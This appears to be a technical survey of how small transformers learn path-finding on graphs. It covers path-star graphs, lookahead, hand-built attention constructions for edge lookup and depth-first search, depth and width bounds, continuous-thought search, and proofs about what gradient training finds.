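# Path-finding and graph search with written steps in small transformers

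## The path-finding task and how a transformer reads and writes it

Path-finding is the problem of getting from one point of a network to another along the links between them. Textbook algorithms solve it exactly and fast, but machine learning researchers have returned to it as a test for small transformers, neural networks of the type behind today's large language models. They train a transformer to read a list of links as text and write out a route one point at a time, then study how it finds the route or why it fails. The task also stands in for more familiar reasoning. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues, 2024) turns such puzzles into sentences, so that a rule like "if Alice is a mammal, Alice is warm-blooded" is a link, and a route from the premise to the conclusion is a proof.

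### Graphs, paths and lookahead

A directed graph consists of nodes and edges. Each edge is an ordered pair of nodes, so the edge 8 → 2 leads from 8 to 2 but not back. A path is a sequence of nodes in which an edge leads from each node to the next. Node B is reachable from node A if a path leads from A to B.

The connectivity task is to determine, for every pair of nodes, whether a path joins them. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, compute this in a standard way, by taking powers of a table A. The table has a 1 in row i, column j wherever an edge leads from i to j, and a 1 in every diagonal cell. The entry in row i, column j of the power Aᵏ is positive exactly when j can be reached from i in at most k edges. Their graphs are undirected, meaning that edges run both ways, but the rule also holds for directed graphs.

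A ten-node graph from Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, makes this concrete. The start node is 4, and three arms leave it:

- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6
- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3

The goal is 7, so the answer is 4 8 2 7. The start node, 4, has three children (nodes that one edge leads to): 8, 5 and 9. The goal is reachable only from 8, so choosing the first step is a connectivity problem. This is the only real choice. After it, every node has a single outgoing edge, so the model only needs edge lookup, which means finding the edge that leaves the current node and copying its other end.

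Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, introduced graphs of this shape and called them path-star graphs. In their notation, G(d, l) has d arms, each l nodes long including the start node, for a total of d(l − 1) + 1 nodes. The example is G(3, 4), where a model that picks an arm at random succeeds with probability 1/d = 1/3. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, don't count the start node, so they would write the same graph as G(3, 3).

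How hard is the first step? Saparov and colleagues measure it by lookahead, the number of edges one must search before the right next node stands apart from the wrong ones:

L = min{ |P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ| }

Here |P| is the number of edges on the path from start to goal, and each |Sᵢ| is the number of edges on some other path that leaves the start and otherwise shares nothing with P. The formula takes a minimum because there are two ways to identify the right branch. One is to follow it to the goal, which takes |P| edges. The other is to follow all the wrong branches until they end, which takes as many edges as the longest of them has. In the example both numbers are 3, so the lookahead is 3. Removing 6 and 3 from the ends of the wrong branches lowers it to 2, since both branches then end after two edges without reaching 7, which leaves 8 as the only possible next step. Removing only 6 leaves the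 lookahead at 3, because the other wrong branch still has three edges.

The formula assumes a search outward from the start, but searching backward from the goal can take less computation. In a graph G(d, 3), the node just before the goal is also the first step, so a single backward lookup finds it. Xu and colleagues therefore leave such graphs out of their tests.

Ordinary random graphs are poor tests of lookahead. When Saparov and colleagues generated ten million of them with 41 nodes each, nearly all had a lookahead of 1 or 2, and values above 6 were extremely rare. A path-star graph instead has a fixed lookahead of l − 1. Its arms all have the same length and structure, so a model cannot find the answer from the length of a branch or the number of edges at a node.

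### The graph as text

The transformer receives the example as one continuous line of text, an edge list in random order followed by the query. From left to right, the line consists of:

- the first three edges: 9 1 | 10 6 | 8 2
- the middle three edges: 2 7 | 1 3 | 4 8
- the last three edges: 4 5 | 5 10 | 4 9
- the query, start before goal: 4 7

Each symbol is a token, an item from a fixed vocabulary. The label 10 is one token, not two digits, and has no arithmetic relation to 9. Within a pair, the node nearer the start comes first, so the text preserves the direction of each edge. The order of the pairs doesn't matter. Frydenlund adds a marker after every edge and a few more around the query and at the two ends, which brings the whole example, including the answer, to 37 tokens.

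Other papers vary the format in ways that matter later. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) uses two different tokens for each node, one for when it is the tail of an edge and one for when it is the head. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) puts the goal before the start node, so the prompt always ends with the start node.

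### Next node, path or search trace

Researchers ask for different outputs on the same graph, and results for one of them need not hold for another.

| Output | For the example | Acceptable nodes after 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Next node only | 8 | 8 |
| Path | 4 8 2 7 | 8 |
| Search trace with returns | 4 5 10 6 10 5 4 8 2 7 | 5, 8 or 9 |

Saparov and colleagues ask the model for only the next node in their main experiments. Xu and colleagues do the same, reasoning that in a path-star graph the rest of the path is trivial once the first node is right. When other graphs contain several routes to the goal, Saparov and colleagues pick one at random as the training target, but at test time they accept any node on a route to the goal.

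A path output contains only the route. Bachmann and Nagarajan, Frydenlund, and the more recent *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) all use this format. Brinkmann and colleagues use it on binary trees of 16 nodes, where the tree can branch again after the first step, so the model may face several choices in a row. A tree has exactly one path between any two nodes, so the correct answer does not depend on which search method the researchers used to produce it.

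A search trace records the whole search, including wrong turns. The traces of Ma and Sojoudi follow depth-first search (DFS), which goes down one branch to its end before trying another. If the current node has an unvisited child, the search moves to one such child. Otherwise it goes back to the stack parent, the node from which it first entered the current one. It stops when it reaches the goal, or when it is back at the start and all the start's children have been visited. In the example, the search enters the arm through 5 and reaches 6, which has no outgoing edge. It returns through 10 and 5 to 4, where 8 and 9 are still unvisited, then moves to 8 and arrives at 7.

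That is one of five valid traces. A lucky search writes 4 8 2 7, which is identical to the path. Two traces explore one wrong arm first and contain ten nodes, and two explore both wrong arms and contain sixteen. Writing out the search can make the output longer, but it makes each decision easier because the model doesn't have to look ahead. The model relies on memory instead. At every node it has to work out which children already occur in the trace, and at a dead end it has to find the stack parent.

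Some written searches omit the returns. For their DFS experiment, Saparov and colleagues use a trace that lists only visited nodes, which for the same search would read 4 5 10 6 8 2 7. The model then has to jump from 6 straight to an unvisited child of 4. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) also has a model write the order of visits, on trees, where the main difficulty is deciding when to return to a parent. In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), the model first writes the path from the goal to the root and then the path back, which here would give 7 2 8 4 8 2 7. This output contains no wrong turns, but its first half writes out the work that a model giving only the path must do before it writes the first step.

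### What happens inside a transformer

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) presents the transformer as a left-to-right language model, which takes in a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. One part of the vector depends on the token's identity and another on its position. Most designs add the two parts, but Saparov and colleagues concatenate them so that they stay easy to tell apart. Without position vectors or any restriction on which tokens can attend to which, attention would treat the edge list as an unordered collection of labels, and nothing would link the 8 to the 2 beside it.

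Attention then moves information between positions. Each position i produces three vectors from its current one by multiplying it with learned matrices. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the first of them, the query qᵢ, as a specification of the kind of information wanted. The key kᵢ is what queries from other positions match against, and the value vᵢ is the content that a match passes on. The usual calculation runs as follows:

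1. For each position j that i may read, compute the score qᵢ · kⱼ, a single number that is large when query and key fit each other. Implementations also divide it by a constant.
2. Turn the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total.
3. Add up the values vⱼ, each multiplied by its weight.

The exponential makes this step act almost like a copy when one score stands out. With three positions and scores of 5, 0 and 0, the weights come to about 0.987, 0.007 and 0.007, and the result is nearly the first value alone. Edge lookup is a copy of this sort. (Some proofs replace the exponential with a plain linear weighting, which is easier to analyse.)

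One such unit is an attention head. A layer contains one or more heads, usually followed by a small network that works on each position separately. Each part adds its result to the position's vector. Brinkmann and colleagues write this as xᵢˡ = xᵢˡ⁻¹ + aᵢˡ + mᵢˡ, where xᵢˡ is the vector at position i after layer l, aᵢˡ is the result from attention and mᵢˡ is the result from the small network. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) describes a complete model with only one layer, one head, a vocabulary of 12 tokens and vectors of two numbers.

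Within one layer, a position can collect only the information that other positions held when the layer began. A calculation that depends on an earlier result therefore has to wait for the next layer, and the number of layers is fixed once training starts. The model can get around this limit by outputting a node as a written step and reading it back as input, which gives it another pass through all its layers with the previous result available.

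Most of these models also have a causal mask, which stops each position from attending to later ones. In the example, "9 1" opens the shuffled edge list and "4 9" closes it, so the vector at "9 1" cannot encode that 9 is a child of the start. The query comes after the graph, so no position in the edge list can attend to the goal, and any computation that depends on 7 must happen at the few positions after it. Saparov and colleagues drop the mask in their main models because their edges come in random order, and Ye and colleagues also work without one. Results from those models may not apply to ordinary language models, which keep the mask, although Saparov and colleagues saw the same difficulty with larger graphs when they trained models with it.

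To predict the next token, the network takes the vector at the final position after the last layer, converts it into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities.

### Training on the correct answer, writing without it

A model trained on path outputs learns to assign high probability to the correct answer, token by token. For the example, once the start node is in place, the probability of the answer splits into a product:

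p(8 | prompt, 4) × p(2 | prompt, 4 8) × p(7 | prompt, 4 8 2)

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of these factors. If the model gives 8 a probability of one third and is nearly certain of 2 and 7, the loss is about 1.1, and almost all of it comes from the first step. Frydenlund counts only the answer in the loss, because the edges in the prompt are random and no model could predict them.

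In every factor the nodes to the right of the bar are the correct ones, whatever the model itself would have written. This is teacher forcing. It is efficient, since the causal mask allows one pass over the sequence to produce all the predictions without any position seeing its own answer. In use there is no correct answer to supply. The model writes a node, that node joins the input, and the model predicts again. Bachmann and Nagarajan insist on keeping the two situations apart, and the example shows why. Suppose that a model takes 5 as its first step:

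| Prediction | Training: nodes supplied | Training: target | Use: nodes written so far | Use: edge lookup gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 4 | 8 | 4 | no single answer; the model writes 5 |
| Second | 4 8 | 2 | 4 5 | 10 |
| Third | 4 8 2 | 7 | 4 5 10 | 6 |

Once the model has written 5, it finds 10 and 6 by the same edge lookup that yields 2 and 7 in training. The resulting path exists in the graph but ends at the wrong node. In training, looking up the edge from the supplied node gives the correct prediction at every step except the first, which allows what Bachmann and Nagarajan call the Clever Hans cheat.

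A better-known worry about models that condition on their own output is that small errors accumulate. Bachmann and Nagarajan calculate that with an error rate of 1% per token, about 86% of 200-token answers contain at least one mistake. This is a serious concern for long search traces, but it does little to explain why a model goes wrong at the first step of a four-node path.

### Graphs in the prompt and graphs in the weights

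In the tasks so far, each prompt contains its own graph. A network can also learn one fixed graph during training and answer questions about it from memory. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) did this with path-star graphs of up to 50,000 nodes in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. Their training data contained every edge as a separate item, along with paths to some of the goals. The test prompt contained only a goal whose path the model had never seen. In the earlier example, a model that had learned 4 → 8, 8 → 2 and 2 → 7 separately would receive 7 and have to write 4 8 2 7.

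The models reached up to 100% accuracy on the first step, even when that step was the only part of the path in the loss. Models of the same kind fail on far smaller graphs when the graph is in the prompt. Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute the success to the token vectors. During training, the vectors for nodes on the same arm moved closer together, so the correct first step was the child of the start node whose vector was closest to the goal's. Models can't use this method when every prompt reassigns the labels, because a label then has no fixed place in any graph. Results from one setting are therefore weak evidence about the other, even though the two share a graph diagram and a task name.

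### Why small, artificial graphs

The correct method for finding a path on a path-star graph is clear. It works backward from the goal. If the goal is 7, the method finds the pair that ends in 7, which is "2 7", then the pair that ends in 2, which is "8 2", then "4 8", and reverses the result. Researchers can compare a trained network against this procedure step by step, and also against known shortcuts. For connectivity, Ye and colleagues point to a crude rule based on how many edges each node has. The rule gives the right answer on most random graphs but fails on a graph made of two separate chains. Testing a model on such chains therefore helps show whether it uses the algorithm or the shortcut, which a high score on random graphs cannot show.

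Random labels also guard against a model succeeding by recalling graphs from training. Bachmann and Nagarajan draw node labels from 100 possibilities and train on 200,000 graphs. Ten nodes can be labeled in about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways, so there is practically no chance that a test graph also appeared in training.

The guard is imperfect because, as Bachmann and Nagarajan note, a model could ignore the labels and memorise where the answer appears in the list for each order of the edges. Nine edges have 362,880 orders, and the eight edges of G(2, 5), the smallest graph in their main experiments, have only 40,320, fewer than the number of training examples. Success on very small graphs is therefore weaker evidence of a general method than the count of labellings suggests, and failure on them is more striking.

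Small models are also easier to examine and retrain. The network of Brinkmann and colleagues has 1.2 million parameters and six layers with one attention head each, so a person can examine every head. Training takes little enough compute to repeat, which matters because the outcome can depend on the random starting weights. Frydenlund trained each configuration 11 times, and under some modified versions of the task only a fraction of the runs learned it.

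The evidence on how transformers find paths comes from several kinds of work. Some researchers set the weights by hand, which proves that a network of a given size can carry out a search but not that training would produce those weights. Others prove results about what training produces, for simplified networks and carefully chosen data. A third group examines the internal computations of trained networks to find out how particular models reach an answer. Controlled experiments, which change one feature of the data or the training objective at a time, show what determines whether a model learns the first step or guesses it. Tests of large language models check how much of this carries over to systems with far more parameters and a training history that outsiders mostly cannot see.

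## Constructions that show what a transformer can compute

Researchers have set a transformer's weights by hand to make it look up edges, run a complete depth-first search, or search internally before writing anything. Each construction has a proof that the network gives a correct output for every input of a certain kind, and some also have a proof that smaller networks must fail.

### Edge lookup in two layers

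Suppose the model has just written 8 and has to write 2 next. The edge list contains the pair "8 2", but as two separate tokens. At first, the vector at the 2 contains nothing about the 8 to its left. A single attention step from the current node could find the 8 in the edge list by its label, but it could only copy another 8 from there.

Ma and Sojoudi therefore have every position in the first layer attend to the position just before it and copy the label there, so the 2 in "8 2" now holds its source, 8, as well as its own label. In the second layer, the current node's query is its own label, and the keys are the copied source labels. If the current node is 8, its query matches the only token with 8 as its source, and the attention head copies that token's own label, 2, which is the next node.

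This works only if the network keeps copied labels apart from original ones. Otherwise the query for 8 would also match the pair "4 8", where 8 is the target. The construction divides each vector into four blocks of N numbers, where N is the number of nodes. Within a block, a node is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that node's place and 0 everywhere else. After the first layer, the blocks contain the following:

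| Token | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in the pair "8 2" | empty | empty | 8 (source) | 2 (own label) |
| 10 in the written trace, after 5 | 10 (own label) | 5 (previous node) | empty | empty |

The separator after each edge has no node label, so the first token of a pair copies nothing from the pair before it.

To find the previous position, the construction represents position i as a point on a circle at angle iα, for a small fixed α. The query rotates this point back by α. The score of position j is then β cos((j − i + 1)α), which is largest at j = i − 1. If β is large enough, nearly all the attention weight goes to that position, and at most δ leaks to the others. The network then doubles each copied number, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0. With δ = 0.1, the correct label has a strength of at least 0.9 after copying, which becomes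 at least 0.8. Any other label has a strength of at most 0.1, which becomes at most −0.8 and is then replaced with 0. The copy therefore always identifies the correct node, with a strength between 0.8 and 1.

Both layers can work with information from earlier positions alone, so a causal mask would not get in the way.

### Depth-first search with two heads

Besides edge lookup, DFS requires a record of the visited children and a way to find the stack parent. The two-layer network of Ma and Sojoudi gets both from the written trace. Its second layer has two attention heads, and their scores serve directly as weights, without the exponential, so that several matches can add up:

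- The forward head adds c₁ to every child of the current node. It subtracts c₁ from a node each time that node occurs in the trace.
- The backtracking head takes every move in the trace that entered or left the current node. It adds c₂ to the node where the move began and subtracts c₂ from the node where it ended.

If the search has gone from the current node to a child and come back, the departure subtracts c₂ from the child and the return adds c₂ to it, so the two moves cancel. The move that first entered the current node has no matching return, so it leaves c₂ on the stack parent. The network can therefore recover the parent from the trace every time, without storing a stack.

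The network sets each head's negative totals to 0 before adding the two results. Without this step, the forward head's penalty for visited nodes would cancel the stack parent's score.

The constants must satisfy c₁ > c₂ > 0 and δ ≤ (c₁ − c₂)/(4c₁). With c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 1 the limit on leakage is 0.125, so 0.1 is small enough. The final scores then fall into three separate bands:

- an unvisited child gets at least c₁(1 − 2δ) = 1.6
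- the stack parent gets between c₂(1 − 2δ) = 0.8 and c₂ = 1
- any other node gets at most 2δc₂ = 0.2

In the example graph, suppose that the search has explored the arm through 5 and is on its way back. The model has written 4 5 10 6 10 5. These are the scores for its next two moves:

| Node | At 5, after 4 5 10 6 10 5 | At 4, after 4 5 10 6 10 5 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 to 1 (stack parent) | 0 (current node) |
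| 5 | 0 (current node) | 0 to 0.2 (visited child) |
| 10 | 0 to 0.2 (visited child) | 0 |
| 8 and 9 | 0 | 1.6 to 2 (unvisited children) |
| 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 | 0 | 0 |

At node 5, the only child is 10. The forward head adds at most 2 for the edge from 5 to 10 but subtracts 4 because 10 occurs twice in the trace. The total is negative, so it becomes 0. Three moves start or end at node 5. The move to 10 and the return from 10 cancel, except for a remainder of at most 0.2 when the two copied labels differ in strength. The move from 4 to 5 leaves at least 0.8 on node 4, so the model writes 4.

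At node 4, the forward head adds at most 2 to the score of each of the three children. Node 5 then loses 4 because it appears twice in the trace, while 8 and 9 lose nothing. The backtracking head has no parent to select, because 4 is the start node and the moves to 5 and back cancel out. The model therefore writes 8 or 9, both valid DFS moves.

Ma and Sojoudi prove that the highest-scoring node is a valid move for every unfinished DFS trace on every directed graph, including graphs with cycles. They also give the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A trace on a graph with N nodes has at most 2N − 2 moves, since each forward move enters a new node and each return undoes one forward move.

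The theorem assumes that the model always writes the node with the highest score. Sampling would be much less reliable with these constants, because a node with a score of 0 still has some probability of being chosen. At node 4, the invalid nodes would together have more than a third of the probability. Multiplying both constants by 10 fixes this by widening the gaps between scores without changing their order.

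### What a single layer would need

A single layer might make up for the missing preparation if it were large enough. Ma and Sojoudi measure a layer's size as heads × width × precision, where width is the length of the vectors and precision is the number of bits per number. This product is the amount of information that one layer of attention can deliver to one position. They prove that on dense graphs, a one-layer transformer needs a size of order N² even to name the only child of a given node.

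The proof uses a communication problem called INDEX. Alice has a list of M bits, and Bob has a number i. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing i, and Bob must then name the i-th bit. Her message needs at least M bits, because with fewer, two different lists would produce the same message, and Bob would be wrong about one of them at a position where they differ.

A one-layer transformer that always finds the right child would solve this problem as follows:

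1. Alice and Bob describe a graph with M edges. For each edge, Alice picks one of two possible targets according to her bit.
2. Bob gives the i-th edge the source q and gives all other edges different sources. The only child of q now reveals the i-th bit.
3. The transformer's output at q depends on a weighted sum over all positions. Alice adds up the part that comes from her target tokens and sends it to Bob.
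4. Bob adds the rest, reads off the child of q and names the bit.

Alice's message has roughly heads × width × precision bits, so this product must be at least of order M. The proof places the edges in a grid, which fits about N²/9 of them into N nodes, for example 1,089 edges into 100 nodes.

The argument fails with a second layer because the target tokens can copy their sources before the final position reads them. Alice can then no longer calculate their contribution without knowing Bob's choice. The two-layer DFS network has a fixed number of heads, vectors of 4N + 3 numbers and a precision of order log N, which gives a size of order N log N. Exact DFS needs nearly this size, because distinguishing the 2^N possible sets of visited nodes takes N bits.

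This measure ignores the number of parameters, which is of order N² for full weight matrices whether the network has one layer or two. It also ignores running time, and a dense graph already takes order N² tokens to write down. The bound actually depends on the number of edges. A tree or a path-star graph has only N − 1 edges, so the same argument gives a bound of order N, which is below the size of the two-layer network. The theorem therefore doesn't show that one layer is too small for the graphs in most path-finding experiments.

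### Looking ahead with more layers

The two-layer network has no basis for preferring one unvisited child to another. With more layers, it can check before each move which children lead to the goal within a limited number of edges. For k ≥ 3 layers, Ma and Sojoudi prove that this limit, the horizon, can be L = 1 + 2^(k−3) edges from the current node. Their network works like this:

1. The first layer copies labels as before and also gives every position the goal.
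2. The second layer gives each edge u → v two lists, one of the nodes within one step of u and one of the nodes within one step of v.
3. Each further layer except the last doubles the reach of both lists. For every node already on a list, the network looks up what that node can reach and adds it.
4. The last layer checks, for each unvisited child v of the current node, whether the goal is on v's list. If any child passes, the model moves to the one with the lowest label. If none passes, it makes an ordinary DFS move.

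The horizon is one more than the reach of the lists, because the step from the current node to v also counts.

| Layers | Reach of each list | Horizon in edges | Largest l at which the model goes straight to the goal in G(d, l) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 8 | 32 | 33 | 34 |
| 10 | 128 | 129 | 130 |

In the example graph, the goal (node 7) is three edges from the start (node 4). A four-layer network finds 7 on the list for node 8 and writes 4 8 2 7. A three-layer network finds no child of 4 within one step of the goal, so it takes the child with the lowest label, 5, and writes 4 5 10 6 10 5 4 8 2 7.

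The check gives only a yes or a no, so the model can still take a detour. Suppose node 1 has edges to 2 and 3, node 2 has an edge to 3, and the goal is 3. With a horizon of 2, both children pass. The model picks the child with the lower label and writes 1 2 3, although 1 3 is shorter.

A longer horizon doesn't guarantee a fast search. Ma and Sojoudi work out the worst case for a stronger rule, which picks the child with the shortest remaining route through unvisited nodes. If n nodes are reachable from the start, and n is at least L + 2, the shortest distance divided by the number of moves can fall to (L + 1)/(2n − L − 3). For n = 100, that is about 0.015 with a three-layer network's horizon and 0.21 with an eight-layer network's. The worst case arises when the goal lies one edge beyond the horizon and the search first follows a long dead-end chain to its end and back. The construction does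 not implement this stronger rule, so even these worst-case figures don't apply to it.

Unlike the DFS network, the lookahead network needs attention without a causal mask and very precise numbers. A causal mask would stop the edge "8 2" from attending to "2 7", which comes later in the shuffled list. The precision is needed because the network stores its lists as counts of the ways to reach each node. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies counts together, so the number of bits in the proof grows as fast as the horizon. For ten layers and 100 nodes, the proof's upper limit on a count is about 1,800 bits long, while neural networks normally use numbers of 32 bits or fewer. Saparov and colleagues also found sets of reachable nodes that grow with depth in trained networks, but those networks must store them in fewer bits.

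### Search with no written steps

A model that must answer immediately has to do the whole search within its layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a number of layers proportional to log n is enough to decide whether a path joins two given nodes in a graph of n nodes. Their network applies the doubling idea to all pairs of nodes at once. It starts from the table A of the connectivity task, in which every edge and every diagonal cell is marked. In each round, it marks (i, j) if for some node k it has already marked both (i, k) and (k, j). After ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds, it has marked every pair of nodes joined by a path.

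Each round takes two layers, and preparation and the final answer take 18 more, so the total for a graph of n nodes is 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉. Doubling the number of nodes therefore adds two layers. The ten-node example needs 26 layers, and a graph of 128 nodes needs 32.

The input grows much faster than the number of layers. For a graph with n nodes, the network needs n² tokens for the table of edges and another n³ blank tokens, one for each combination of i, k and j. That means 1,000 blank tokens for ten nodes and about 2.1 million for 128. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 80 layers would be enough for 2.1 billion nodes and call such limits practically unbounded. But a graph of that size would need about 10²⁸ blank tokens, so the input would become unmanageable long before depth became the limit.

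A fixed number of layers almost certainly can't do the same for graphs of every size, although the evidence rests on unproved conjectures. If its width grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length, a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with gates that count their inputs. Complexity theorists generally believe that connectivity lies outside this class. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer can still solve only problems in TC⁰ when it writes on the order of log n steps. A model that relies on written steps therefore needs more than that, and the DFS network writes up to 2n − 2.

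*Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) derives a logarithmic lower bound on the number of layers from a different conjecture, about how fast parallel computers can tell one long cycle from two shorter ones. Fewer layers might suffice if the vectors' length grew in proportion to the size of the graph, or if the number of blank tokens grew faster than any polynomial. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) explores the first possibility and ranks graph tasks by the width that a constant-depth transformer needs.

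Attention lets a transformer solve graph connectivity in logarithmic depth. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) contrasts this with graph neural networks, which pass information only along the graph's edges and need polynomial depth for the same task. In a transformer, any position can attend to any other, so information can move directly between distant parts of the graph.

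### Written steps that hold more than one node label

In the DFS network of Ma and Sojoudi, a written step is an ordinary node label, and the network computes the state of the search from the edge list and the trace. Dutta, Chakrabarty and Das (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree*, put the state into the written steps instead. Their input has one token per node, listing all of that node's neighbours, so the network doesn't need a layer to assemble the edges. Each output is a vector of 6n + 3 numbers that contains the current node, its parent, its neighbours and the set of visited nodes, and the model reads the whole vector back.

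The first layer counts the unvisited neighbours of the current node and determines whether to go on or return. In the second layer, one head finds the unvisited neighbour with the lowest index and another finds the parent. A complete search of an n-node tree, including the return to the start, takes 2(n − 1) steps, or 18 for the ten-node example.

Dutta and colleagues also construct a two-layer network for Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from a start node to every other node when all edges have positive lengths. At each of n − 1 steps, the network updates the distances of the current node's neighbours and then moves to the nearest unvisited node. In the example, where every edge has length 1, the first three steps visit nodes 5, 8 and 9, the next three visit the nodes at distance 2, and the last three visit 7, 6 and 3. Unlike either form of DFS, Dijkstra's algorithm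 guarantees shortest distances. Dutta and colleagues see a computational advantage in attention finding the nearest node in a single step. This saves written steps but not total work, because attention still computes a score for every token.

The two layers in these constructions are also more powerful than ordinary ones. Attention puts all its weight on a single token, and some operations multiply one part of a vector by another, for example to combine "neighbour" with "unvisited". Ordinary transformers don't have this multiplication as a basic operation, and Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that replacing it with standard feed-forward networks would change the number of layers in several cases. The equal layer counts of the two DFS constructions are therefore not directly comparable.

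A written step can also hold several search frontiers at once. With continuous thoughts, the model feeds its output vector back as the next input without choosing a node. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, construct a two-layer network whose vector after c steps is a scaled sum of the vectors for all nodes within c edges of the start. In the example, the vector holds one node at first, then four, then seven, and after three steps all ten. Attention matches all of these nodes to their outgoing edges at once, so the number of steps depends on the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between any two connected nodes, and not on the number of dead ends. The best result Zhu and colleagues could cite for ordinary written steps needed on the order of n² steps. Ma and Sojoudi's DFS has since reduced this to 2n − 2, which narrows the advantage of continuous thoughts.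 Both constructions use vectors whose length grows with the number of node labels. Zhu and colleagues' network also has an easier task, since it only has to identify which of two candidate nodes is reachable. In the example, its vector after three steps shows that 7 is reachable, but it doesn't show that the route starts with 8, because every arm is in the same sum. *MUX* (2026) proves that continuous vectors can also keep the newly reached nodes distinguishable from all those reached so far. With the edge list, that is enough to trace a shortest route back from the goal.

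### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

None of these constructions shows that training would find the same weights, and some of the weights are extreme. To accept every ten-node graph, the DFS network must allow for 322 positions, which puts neighbouring positions very close together on the circle. Keeping the leakage down to 0.1 then requires a β of about one million. Other position encodings could do the same job with smaller numbers, but the proof gives no reason to expect that training would find any of them.

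Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to track a running product of permutations, and the depth the models needed grew with the logarithm of the input length, as the theory predicts. They ran no such experiment for connectivity, so this result is only indirect evidence about that task.

For continuous representations, the results differ with the set-up. Gu and Fu (2026), in *Emergence of Frontier Superposition*, study networks that search random graphs in a single pass and must hold the frontier in their layers. They prove that training on the final answer alone does not produce the constructed solution, because the training signal weakens too much on its way back to the early layers. If nodes have four outgoing edges on average, the signal halves with every layer. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, also trained without showing any intermediate steps, but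 used four-layer models that feed their own vectors back as input. The internal states of these models followed a forward search over several edges. When Cheng and Zhang replaced one such state with the state from a slightly altered graph, the answer often changed to match the altered graph. They note that other researchers have found similar patterns in models without this feedback, but those patterns did not always affect the answer.

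In *Reasoning by Superposition*, a trained two-layer model also developed attention patterns close to those of the construction, but its training included a correct path for every example. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) later proved in *Emergence of Superposition* that gradient training can produce the mechanism in a simplified network. Ma and Sojoudi prove a comparable result for their DFS heads, but they set the first layer by hand and choose a special set of training examples.

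## Proofs about what training finds

Researchers prove what training finds by choosing a network's starting weights and calculating how training changes them until the network solves the task. This is very hard for an ordinary transformer because the effect of each weight depends on all the others, so the analyses below simplify the network until a few equations describe its training. In two, the network trains on correct written answers. The other two use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own steps and receives a reward if it ends in the right place.

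In all of these proofs, training is a form of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small distance in the direction that most improves the loss or the reward. Some use gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, where continuous time t replaces the number of steps.

### Depth-first search from a single graph

Ma and Sojoudi start from their two-layer DFS network. They keep the first layer as they built it, so every token holds the label before it. In the second layer, they fix what the heads copy and train only where the heads attend. That leaves four trainable N × N matrices, where N is the number of nodes.

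Every training example is the same graph with different labels. In the experiment, which uses 16 nodes, one version of this graph has the chain 15 → 14 → 13 → 1 and eight edges from node 1 to nodes 2 through 9. The other four nodes have no edges, and one of them is the goal, so the search never finds it. Training covers the part of the trace that enters node 1 from 13, visits the eight children in turn and returns to 13, which takes 18 moves. The proof averages the loss over all possible relabellings, of which there are about 21 trillion for 16 nodes.

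Averaging over all relabellings makes the proof manageable. Each label plays every role equally often, so nothing in training distinguishes label 3 from label 12. An entry in one of the matrices can then depend only on whether its row and column belong to the same label, so each matrix contains only two different numbers, one along the diagonal and one everywhere else. Ma and Sojoudi prove that matrices that start in this form keep it throughout training. With 16 nodes, this reduces 1,024 weights to eight.

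After a short initial phase, the model's choice depends mainly on two scores. Let F be the score of an unvisited child and B the score of the stack parent. Training raises each score at a rate roughly proportional to the probability that the model still gives to wrong nodes:

- When the search has to go back, the parent competes with nodes whose scores stay bounded. The probability of an error is then proportional to e^(−B), so B grows at that rate, which gives B ≈ log t.
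- When the search has to go forward, the strongest competitor is the parent. The probability of an error is proportional to e^(B−F), so F grows at that rate. Since e^B is proportional to t, e^F grows in proportion to t², which gives F ≈ 2 log t.

The forward score grows twice as fast because it has to stay ahead of a score that is itself growing. Forward moves also push B down a little, but only by a bounded amount. With a learning rate of 1, the theorem gives:

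F = 2 log t + O(1), B = log t + O(1), L ≤ C · t^(−(N−1)/N)

O(1) stands for bounded terms, and C does not depend on t. L is the largest total loss over all directed graphs with N nodes and all valid, unfinished DFS traces, counting every valid next move as correct. As the gap between F and B grows, the model also becomes reliable when it samples its moves, which it was not with the hand-set constants 2 and 1.

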